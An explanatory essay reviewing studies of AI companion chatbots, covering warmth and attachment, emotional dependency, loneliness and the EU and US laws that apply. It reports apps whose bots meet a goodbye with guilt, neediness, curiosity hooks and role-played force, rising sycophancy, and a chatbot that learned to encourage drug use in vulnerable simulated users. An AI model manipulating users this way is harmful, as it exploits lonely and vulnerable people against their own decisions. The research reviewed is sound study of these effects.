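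The study's weak point is its measure of wanting, a single question about sadness. The increase came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and paid daily work. Losing the work can't explain why the increase was steeper with a warm chatbot, but it may explain much of the increase that everyone showed. The researchers also fixed the number of conversations, so they could not see whether people would have chosen to talk more. That would have tested wanting more directly, as counting pecks does for a gull chick.

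At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But people with warm chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones, and some participants may have said goodbye only to be polite.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell:

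| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0 per cent of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. This is a strong term for a group that includes people whose wanting and liking changed only slightly. Wanting rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have been in this group. The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking still tended to move together.

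Warmth made the pattern more common. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed it. The difference was one more person in every 11 when warm chatbots discussing emotional topics were compared with cold ones discussing politics. This is some evidence of the separation expected from a superstimulus, but the effect is modest and appeared in a minority of people.

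### The most effective dose

Attachment, engagement and interest in AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower with the warmest chatbot. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine expresses extravagant emotion or claims to have a personal life.

They also used an AI grader to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The average score rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model behaved like the steered chatbot at a dose of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

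Preference training may help to explain the trend, because developers usually collect ratings after short conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage. If they collected ratings after 20 conversations, that advantage would be much smaller. But the dose changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In the team's tests, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, so some of the attachment may be a response to flattery.

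Emotional conversations were more engaging than political ones at first, but this advantage disappeared, while people came to rely on the chatbot more. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, whereas the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to help people rather than directly harming them, though they did not randomly assign people to have either one conversation or a month of them.

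Attachment may not require a specially designed character. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, participants saw it in much the same way as they saw their own companions.

### What happens when users say goodbye

A company can also try to keep users in a conversation when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers ran this conversation 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

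| App | Replies classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. The paper leaves Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, out of that average. The tactics included guilt, neediness, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played force, such as grabbing the user's arm. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A human friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, and excluding that category lowers the average to about 25 per cent or slightly more.

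The audit doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On several apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some may have tried to keep users from leaving because their creators wrote them to be possessive. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its developers had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking. Training for longer conversations therefore doesn't necessarily produce emotional replies to goodbyes, though Chai may have changed its methods since then.

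De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or continue for up to 10 minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.6 | 17.4 |
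| Role-played force | 63 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. According to the paper's summary, engagement rose by up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by about that much, from an average close to zero. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold, which amounted to 82 seconds. The comparison also favours the hook, because a friendly goodbye ends the conversation, while someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply. An ordinary question might have kept people almost as long.

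Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent short protests. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75 per cent of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 per cent the person was polite about it, for example by offering to come back after eight that evening.

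A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed the hook's effect. After a 15-minute conversation, curiosity averaged 67.7 out of 100 with the hook and 52.5 without it, while expected enjoyment hardly differed (56.8 and 57.7). Results were similar after five minutes, so the effect did not depend on the longer conversation. A single sentence briefly separated wanting from liking, as a television cliffhanger can, but the experiment did not show lasting attachment.

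The hook, the most effective tactic, was also the least likely to annoy people. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would react. Replies that were needy or role-played force made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the hook did not. A company that kept the tactics that held users' attention and dropped those that drove users away would probably end up using hooks.

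Such tactics can be hard to recognise. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. They readily noticed sexual role-play or false claims of authority, but often missed flattery or accepted it as normal politeness.

Guilt may matter more in real use than in these experiments, where people had known the chatbot for only minutes. De Freitas argues that a companion that appears distressed can draw on the user's urge to look after others, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone as well as giving up comfort. If so, a needy goodbye from the chatbot should work better on attached users, but no one in these experiments was attached enough to test this.

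### Closeness when people don't know who is writing

Companion chatbots may also appeal to people because of what they write. Previous experiments found that people often rate sympathetic messages from AI above those from humans when they don't know the source. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also feel closer to an AI than to a human.

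Students in Germany exchanged written answers to questions designed to bring strangers together with what they believed was another student. Some received answers that real students had written earlier. Others received answers from six student characters invented by Google's PaLM 2, now a very old model. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

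| Questions | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Small talk | 3.82 | 4.33 |

After personal questions, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners (d ≈ 0.36). After small talk, they felt closer to the humans, though chance could explain that difference. In a separate comparison, closeness grew about as much overall during exchanges with AI partners as with human ones.

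The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (r = 0.24). Kleinert and colleagues think this openness explains the advantage. People risk embarrassment when they reveal something private, so doing so usually shows that they trust the listener. PaLM 2 faced no such risk and the private lives it described were fictional, so it could exaggerate a signal that people have learned to value. This is a closer parallel to the painted rod than simple politeness would be.

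But only six human and six AI partners supplied the answers, and the correlation can't show that openness caused the closeness. The human students had also written quickly, in a room full of strangers. All the answers were prepared in advance, so participants never had a real conversation. It would be much harder for an AI to match old friends, who remember things and turn up in person.

### Relief from loneliness

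People often use AI companions because they help. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief came mainly from feeling heard. It recurred over a week of daily use but did not accumulate. In another study, students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than those without one. About 3 per cent of Replika users in a survey said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. The survey had no comparison group, but even a small chance that these users are right matters a great deal.

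Chatbots fare less well in longer comparisons with people. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 experiment in which students interacted with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. The researchers wanted to test repeated, daily use, according to the part of the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas points out that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

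The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on that experiment, compares chatbots to crisps, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. Many lonely people can't arrange a daily conversation with a willing student, so for them it may be more realistic to compare chatbots with the journal. Chatbots can also encourage contact with other people. In another of Dunn's experiments, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

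### Heavy users

Most people do not use general chatbots as companions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given type of emotional content. A small group showed some types in more than half of their conversations.

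The same teams ran a 28-day trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that none of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Phang and colleagues report that voice users did better than text users after they adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment could bias the comparison, because being assigned a voice may itself have affected how long people used the chatbot.

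Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. This is the result most often cited as evidence of harm, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use. A recent breakup, for example, could make someone both lonely and more likely to talk to a chatbot for hours. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but with less contact with other people. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

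Surveys that follow people over time can at least show whether isolation or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and those who increased their use went on to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, only the first link was clear. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

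In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used companions more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The links were small. An increase of one standard deviation in early use predicted a fall of about 0.03 standard deviations in later wellbeing through continued use, and early use had no clear effect otherwise. The team measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so companions may have displaced friends, or people who had lost friends may have turned to companions.

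Self-selection may also hide harm if the worst affected users do not answer a second survey. It causes the most trouble in studies of people with few human contacts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among those who seek emotional support from companions, but such people already have reasons to be unhappy. The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids this problem when measuring the effects of a chatbot's warmth, because it assigned warmth at random. It does not avoid the problem for heavy use, since nobody had to talk for more than about 10 minutes a day. A useful next study would recruit heavy users willing to accept a daily limit, assign the limit to half of them at random, and see whether they spend the freed time with other people.

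### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative systems outright. Its main rule on manipulation has four conditions, all of which have to be met:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
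3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second rule covers systems that exploit a person's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

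The warm chatbots in the steering trial would probably be legal, because people knew they were talking to an AI and a month of use did them no measurable harm. The goodbye tactics come closer to being illegal. A companion that claims to need the user is arguably deceptive, and some people stay after deciding to leave, but 82 extra seconds is not significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case against an app that used such tactics every night on a lonely 14-year-old who was losing sleep, and would need evidence of that kind of harm. The word "purposefully" is also open to dispute when a model has picked up a tactic from its training or from a character's description.

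The chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable simulated users is the strongest candidate for a ban among the systems in these experiments. Serious harm would be easy to foresee if a company released one like it.

In the United States, two early state laws deal specifically with companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and a notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think it is. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them and remind them at least every three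 hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue.

Neither law specifically bans chatbots from using guilt or hooks when a user says goodbye. The required reminders that the chatbot is artificial may do little to prevent attachment, since participants in the steering trial knew it was artificial and still grew attached. California's break reminder is better targeted, but a child who talks for two hours every evening would never see it.
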